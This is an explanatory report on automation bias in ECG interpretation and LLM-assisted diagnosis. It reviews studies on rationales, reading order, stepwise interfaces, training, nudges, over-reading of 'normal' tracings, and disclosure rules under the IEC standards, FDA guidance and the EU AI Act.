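The step-by-step rationale beat the short answer by 7.2 points (p = 0.040). Better advice may explain part of this, since GPT-4 was right on 16 of the 20 cases with the rationale and 15 with the short answer. The short answer, which averaged 63 words, could also include a brief justification. When Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for time taken and text length, the rationale's advantage fell to 2.5 points. That adjustment may be too strict, because a rationale may work by making people read more and think for longer.

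The ranked list gave these radiologists no clear benefit, unlike the four proposed diagnoses in Brno, which always included the correct one. GPT-4's list omitted the correct diagnosis in four of the 20 cases, and the radiologists had to write their own answer instead of selecting one.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that a rationale helps physicians identify and correct a language model's errors. The overall gain doesn't prove this by itself, because radiologists would also improve on average if they became more willing to follow advice that was right 80% of the time. The experiment with lay people and skin images produced that pattern.

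### Exposing an error or selling it

The argument for showing reasons is strongest when a reason is specific enough for the reader to check. Suppose the software prints "atrial flutter" and marks the supposed flutter waves with arrows. If the arrows point at tremor, or at nothing, a competent reader can reject the diagnosis in seconds. Without the arrows, the reader would have to search twelve leads for whatever the software might have mistaken for flutter.

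A claim that something is missing is much harder to test. To refute "no P waves", the reader has to find the P waves, which the software failed to do and the reader may also find difficult. A vague reason such as "changes consistent with ischaemia" is worse, because hardly any tracing could contradict it. Such reasons add to the statement's authority without giving the reader anything new to check. In *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma*, explanations increased dermatologists' confidence and their trust in the system compared with an AI that gave none. The added trust helps only if it is greater for correct diagnoses than for wrong ones.

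An experiment could separate these effects by showing the same ECGs to different readers with no statement, with a statement alone, or with a statement and its reason. Some statements would have to be wrong, and these and their reasons should come from real software, unlike the wrong proposals in Brno, which the researchers invented. The key comparison would be between readers shown a wrong statement alone and readers shown the same statement with a plausible reason.

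Such an experiment would need many more misread ECGs than existing experiments had. Suppose readers are correct 71% of the time when shown only a wrong automated statement, as the British paramedics were, and 65% of the time when the statement comes with a plausible reason. Researchers would need about 940 readings in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting this drop, and probably more because answers from the same reader resemble each other. The Siena experiment had six wrong diagnoses and 44 readers, so it could collect at most 264 such readings.

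The experiment should also vary how easily readers can see from the tracing that the reason is wrong. Some readers would see "no P waves" above an ECG with obvious P waves, and others would see it above one where tremor almost hides them. If reasons expose errors, adding the reason should help readers reject the machine's reading when the P waves are obvious. If reasons mainly persuade, readers should accept the reading of either ECG more often with the reason than without it.

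## Can reading order, training or rules stop a wrong statement from being followed?

Clinicians who read the tracing before they see the automated statement probably follow fewer wrong statements, but they may also gain less from correct ones. In the Siena experiment, readers who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start were far more accurate than those who read the ECG alone first. The evidence that training or rules help is no stronger. Doctors in Pakistan with 20 hours of AI training still did worse when a language model gave them wrong advice. Requiring a physician to check every ECG doesn't guarantee that the physician will notice a mistake.

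### Reading the tracing first

Software can hide its statement until the clinician has entered a diagnosis. A physician reading the ECG of the patient with the tremor would then have no printed answer to accept and need to look for P waves to name the rhythm. If they entered "sinus rhythm with premature beats" and the software then displayed "atrial fibrillation", they would know one of the two readings was wrong.

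Hiding the machine's statement until somebody enters their own reading should help against anchoring and against ending the search too early. It can't help a physician who has already mistaken tremor for atrial fibrillation if the machine made the same mistake, because the statement will then confirm the error. It would also delay a correct "acute MI". A hospital could exempt urgent statements, but then readers would have no protection from false urgent ones.

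Cabitza and colleagues' experiment in Siena tested reading order as well as written reasons. Of the 44 readers, 21 recorded a diagnosis before seeing the AI's, and 23 saw the AI's diagnosis together with the tracing. The table shows their accuracy before they saw any reasons.

| Correct diagnoses | Own reading first | AI's diagnosis from the start |
|---|---|---|
| Less experienced readers | 63% | 83% |
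| More experienced readers | 68% | 82% |

Cabitza and colleagues found that reading order had a statistically significant effect (p < 0.001). Readers who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start were right on 82% of the ECGs, while the AI was right on only 70%, so they can't simply have copied it. Even if they accepted every correct diagnosis from the AI, they must have found the right answer on at least 12 of every 30 ECGs it got wrong, or 40%.

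One explanation the researchers offer is that people who commit to a diagnosis become attached to it and discount good advice. If so, clinicians who read the ECG before seeing the machine's answer are still anchored, but to their own answer.

Some of the gap may have other causes. The readers who saw the AI's diagnosis from the start never gave an unaided one, so we can't check whether the two groups were equally good at these ECGs, although the researchers describe them as equivalent in expertise. Some answers may also be missing. If every reader had answered every question, there would have been 2,180 diagnoses, but the paper reports 1,352 "responses" and doesn't define the term. The AI's first five proposals were all correct, so anyone who stopped early would have seen fewer wrong ones. The paper also doesn't compare the two orders on the six ECGs with wrong proposals, the comparison that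 matters most for automation bias.

Reading the ECG before seeing the AI's proposal did not make people more sceptical of the AI. *Painting the Black Box White* reports that trust in diagnostic AI rose significantly in the group that read first, even though three in ten of the AI's proposals were wrong. By the end, trust did not differ significantly between this group and the group that saw the AI's proposal first.

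Cabitza and colleagues still recommend that clinicians read the ECG before seeing the software's reading when a hospital introduces a system, and again at regular intervals. The recorded first readings would show whether the software was improving diagnoses and whether clinicians were losing skill.

A study of animal X-rays did compare the two reading orders when the AI's advice was wrong. Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, asked 19 veterinary radiologists to look for 33 findings on each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's output from the start, and eight saw it only after recording their own answers. The table covers the findings on which the researchers expected experts to disagree least.

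| Accuracy | AI's output at once | Own answers first |
|---|---|---|
| AI right | 96% | 94% |
| AI wrong | 62% | 66% |

Radiologists who answered before seeing the AI's output were 4 points more accurate when the AI was wrong and 2 points less accurate when it was right. At those rates, answering first would improve average accuracy only if the AI were right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of all findings. With so few radiologists, these differences could easily be due to chance. Answering first also made little difference for findings that needed immediate care. When the AI flagged one of these, radiologists agreed 67% of the time if they saw the flag at once and 65% if they answered first.

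The radiologists who answered first revised only 70 of their 10,560 answers. Those 70 were about 5% of the answers that conflicted with the AI's. When they disagreed with the AI, they were also less likely than the other group to want a colleague's opinion. A hospital that chose this order so that disagreements would prompt a second look might therefore not get that result. But it might not lose much time, since the average time per X-ray was about 190 seconds in both groups.

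Studies of other clinical tasks tend to support showing the output at once. HIFA's *Human-AI teaming in healthcare*, a post on a health information forum, quotes an analysis of 52 clinical studies in which clinicians benefited more when they saw the case and the AI's output together than when they made their own judgement first. Such an average can hide the harm from wrong advice, because accurate systems seldom give wrong advice.

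### Reading in steps

*Interactive Progressive-based Approach to Aid the Human Interpretation of the 12-lead Electrocardiogram* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2015) describes a stricter way to make people read the tracing. Eye-tracking research had found that even experts may spot one abnormality, settle on it and ignore some of the leads. The researchers therefore split the ECG across five screens:

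1. A rhythm strip, for the heart rate and rhythm.
2. Lead II, for the P waves and their timing.
3. The limb leads, for the electrical axis, the ST segment, and the Q and T waves.
4. The chest leads with the rhythm strip, for the QRS complexes and the QT interval.
5. The whole ECG, for misplaced electrodes and the final diagnosis.

The reader has to complete each screen before moving to the next. With the tremor patient's ECG, they would answer questions about P waves on the second screen, well before giving a final diagnosis.

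In the first test of this system, *A computer-human interaction model to improve the diagnostic accuracy and clinical decision-making* (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2016), accuracy was 58.9% with the screens and 45.5% with the standard approach, but readings took six times as long with the screens. The evidence for the 13.4-point gain is borderline. The confidence interval, 4.5 to 22.4 points, excludes zero, but a separate significance test reached only 92%, short of the usual 95%.

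The next version added automated suggestions, which appeared only after the reader had described the waves. The software compared the reader's description with the criteria for each diagnosis and listed each diagnosis for which at least half the criteria matched (Cairns, Bond and colleagues, 2017, *A decision support system and rule-based algorithm to augment the human interpretation*). The suggestions could therefore repeat the reader's mistake. Someone who missed the tremor patient's P waves and reported an irregular rhythm without P waves could get "atrial fibrillation" as a suggestion.

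Readers were right 51.4% of the time with this version and 42.6% with the ordinary ECG, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.19). The average reading took 630 seconds instead of 109. A department with 50 ECGs a day would need almost nine hours to read them instead of an hour and a half. Readers became about two minutes faster as they got used to the system, but that would still leave them several times slower than with the ordinary ECG.

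The lists of suggested diagnoses usually omitted the correct one, unlike the four proposals in Brno. In the 139 readings that the paper breaks down by number of suggestions, the list contained the correct diagnosis in 53 (38%), and the reader gave the correct diagnosis in 58 (42%). The system also told readers to check for misplaced electrodes, but they were no better at detecting them.

*Interactive computing to augment the human interpretation of the 12-lead electrocardiogram* (Cairns, 2018) reports 558 readings by 80 participants across the two studies. The extra time may improve reading in general, but neither study gave readers deliberately wrong statements, so we don't know whether it helps them resist the machine's errors.

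### Training doctors to question the advice

A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025 tested whether doctors trained to use language models would still follow bad advice from one. All 44 doctors had completed a 20-hour course on what the models can do, how to write prompts for them and how to evaluate their output critically. *Trust or Verify?* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) sets out the protocol, and the preprint *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports the results.

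Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. Half received error-free advice, and the other half received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases.

| | Error-free advice | Errors in three cases | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points (−19.7 to −8.3) |
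| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points (−26.6 to −10.0) |

These scores appear to average all six cases. If the errors affected only the three cases that contained them, the reasoning score on those cases would be about 28 points lower. Reading the advice was optional, and only about 70% of physicians did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, so the loss among those who read it could be larger still.

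But like the headline figures from Brno, this drop includes the loss of good advice. The 20 hours of training didn't fully protect these doctors from wrong advice, but the trial had no untrained group, so they might have done even worse without it.

*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a 2026 trial, tested a reminder at the moment of decision. The 72 physicians, again with AI training, each evaluated six cases with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the cases contained deliberate, clinically significant errors. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a colour-coded (traffic-light) accuracy rating for each piece of advice. The researchers calculated this rating by averaging the outputs of three language models from different families.

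The group with the nudge scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, p = 0.016). This is encouraging, but the published abstract gives only the overall score, so it doesn't show whether the nudge helped when the advice was wrong. The physicians also saw both parts of the nudge together, so their separate effects are unknown. The general accuracy figure may have had little effect, and the traffic light may have helped by giving physicians a second opinion rather than by making them more careful.

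Neither trial tested ECG statements. An ECG version of the traffic light could run several programs on the same tracing and warn the reader when they disagreed. It would fail if the programs shared a weakness. For example, programs built around the STEMI criteria could all miss the same blocked artery, and the reader would see a green light.

General training in AI teaches doctors that software makes mistakes, which gives them a reason to doubt a reading of "atrial fibrillation", but only training in ECGs teaches them what to look for, such as P waves that tremor can hide. Distrust alone did not help the NHS junior doctor who could not find the STEMI that the machine had reported.

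### Who has to check the statement?

Professional guidance relies mainly on over-reading, in which an experienced ECG reader reviews and confirms the automated interpretation. Schläpfer and Wellens (2017) call this essential in their review *Computer-Interpreted Electrocardiograms* and warn that inexperienced physicians may accept a wrong diagnosis uncritically, exposing patients to useless tests or dangerous treatment. The American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association also advise against using computer interpretations without expert oversight, according to *Investigating the effect of clinical history before electrocardiogram interpretation*.

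The requirement for experience is sensible. In the Swedish study, primary care physicians corrected only about half of the false diagnoses of atrial fibrillation or flutter, while the cardiologists they consulted corrected all nine that they reviewed. But an expert who never sees the patient, such as a cardiologist signing off ECGs in another building, has a disadvantage. The same paper on clinical history reports that over-readers are more likely than the primary readers to accept a wrong automated interpretation, possibly because they lack access to the patient or the history.

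Correcting a wrong automated reading the next morning can spare a patient months of unnecessary anticoagulants, but it is too late to save heart muscle that died overnight. The American chest pain guideline by Gulati, Levy and colleagues (2021) therefore recommends that staff record an ECG and review it for a STEMI within 10 minutes of the patient's arrival.

### Can a "normal" ECG wait?

Meeting that deadline means interrupting emergency physicians, often while they are treating someone else, and interruptions can cause mistakes. In *Safety of Computer Interpretation of Normal Triage Electrocardiograms*, Hughes, Lewis and colleagues (2017) asked whether physicians could skip the immediate review when the machine printed "normal ECG".

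Researchers collected 855 ECGs from triage (the first assessment on arrival) at the University of North Carolina over 16 weeks. The software called 222 of them (26%) normal, and a cardiologist's final reading differed for 13 of those. Two emergency physicians judged whether the difference would have changed the patient's care at triage. One of them thought it would have changed care for one patient, whom that physician wanted in a bed immediately.

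Hughes and colleagues report that 99% of the machine's "normal" statements were correct (the negative predictive value; 95% confidence interval 97% to 99%). They suggest that physicians may safely skip reviewing these ECGs, which would remove about a quarter of the interruptions for ECG review.

*Should Emergency Physicians be interrupted by ECGs that are read as “Normal” by the computer?*, a post on Dr. Stephen Smith's ECG blog, describes a 30-year-old man who arrived with severe chest pain. The machine printed "normal ECG", but the emergency physician looked at the tracing, suspected a heart attack and ordered another. The second ECG, recorded 15 minutes after the first, showed an obvious STEMI. An angiogram found a completely blocked coronary artery, which doctors opened with a stent. The post argues that the patient might have waited for hours if staff had trusted the printout.

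This case doesn't contradict Hughes and colleagues, because a negative predictive value of 99% implies that some "normal" statements will be wrong. The post also doesn't identify the software, so it may not be the program they tested. But the case does show what can happen when a "normal" statement is wrong. The post also objects that 222 "normal" ECGs are far too few to justify dropping the review, and the confidence interval supports this objection. At the North Carolina rate, a department would see about 720 "normal" ECGs a year. One significant error in 222 would mean about three a year, but an error rate of 3%, the pessimistic end of the interval, would mean about 22.

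The post goes wrong when it says there is a good chance that a "normal" ECG "misses 3% of significant abnormalities". The 3% is a share of the "normal" statements, not of the abnormalities, and it is the edge of the range, not its most likely value. The share of abnormalities that the machine calls normal could be much smaller or much larger, depending on how common they are:

share of heart attacks called normal = (1 − negative predictive value) × share of all ECGs called normal ÷ share of patients having a heart attack

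Suppose 10,000 patients have an ECG at triage, the machine gives 2,600 of them a "normal" statement, and 99% of those statements are correct. In each row below, the 26 wrong statements go to patients with a heart attack.

| Patients having a heart attack | Heart attacks called "normal" | Share of heart attacks called "normal" |
|---|---|---|
| 100 (1%) | 26 | 26% |
| 200 (2%) | 26 | 13% |
| 500 (5%) | 26 | 5% |

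In the first row, the statement is worthless. Since 99% of the patients aren't having a heart attack, a machine that printed "normal" on a random 26% of ECGs would also be right 99% of the time. In the last row, the program is useful, but the figure is still 99%. A department can therefore use the figure to estimate how often a "normal" statement will be wrong among patients like those in the study, but not how many heart attacks the machine will catch. The figure also doesn't apply to patients at much higher risk, such as those with crushing chest pain.

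McLaren's objection to the reassuring studies also applies to Hughes and colleagues, who relied on the cardiologist's reading rather than the patient's eventual diagnosis. If the cardiologists could see the automated statement when they signed, some of their agreement with it may have come from automation bias.

By the study's figures, physicians would have to review 222 "normal" ECGs to find one that mattered, which would take less than two hours at 30 seconds each. Most departments would probably accept that much work to find a blocked artery, though this estimate doesn't account for any mistakes the interruptions cause.

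### What manufacturers must disclose, and where

Clinicians could judge a "normal" statement better if they knew its error rate. Manufacturers have to disclose a good deal of information, but they usually put it in a manual rather than on the tracing the clinician is reading.

Mason, Hancock and Gettes (2007) wrote the second part of the American recommendations on ECGs, a list of standard diagnostic statements issued jointly by the cardiology societies. It gives 117 primary statements, along with secondary statements that suggest possible causes, terms for comparing ECGs, and modifiers such as "possible" and "probable". A common vocabulary makes it less likely that two machines will describe the same finding in different words. But the list attaches no percentages to the modifiers, so a reader who sees "probable atrial fibrillation" can't tell from it how often the software is right.

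An international standard for ECG machines that interpret tracings, IEC 60601-2-51 (2003), called on manufacturers to report the accuracy of their diagnostic statements in the documents supplied with the machine. A later standard for electrocardiographs, IEC 60601-2-25 (2011), replaced it. The 2003 standard is one reason physician's guides contain tables of sensitivity and predictive value. Those tables show accuracy on the manufacturer's test ECGs, not on the clinician's patients.

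American law comes closer to requiring software to give reasons, but not for ECG software. It exempts some decision-support programs from regulation as medical devices if, among other conditions, a health professional can independently review the basis for their recommendations. According to the Food and Drug Administration's guidance on clinical decision support, programs that analyse a signal from the body can't use this exemption, so ECG software remains a regulated device whether or not its reasons can be reviewed.

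Article 13 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that state their accuracy and known limits, and to be transparent enough for the organisations using them to interpret their output. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively. Those people must be able to remain aware of their tendency to rely too much on the output, which the article names as automation bias, and to disregard or override the output. Neither article requires a hospital's ECG machine to print an error rate next to "normal ECG".

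These duties are not yet in force. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, 2026) reports that an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The European Commission had proposed the later date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Many older ECG programs may fall outside the Act, because its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. A neural network that reads ECGs would be covered, but a conventional program that applies fixed voltage thresholds might not be, even if both print the same wrong statement.
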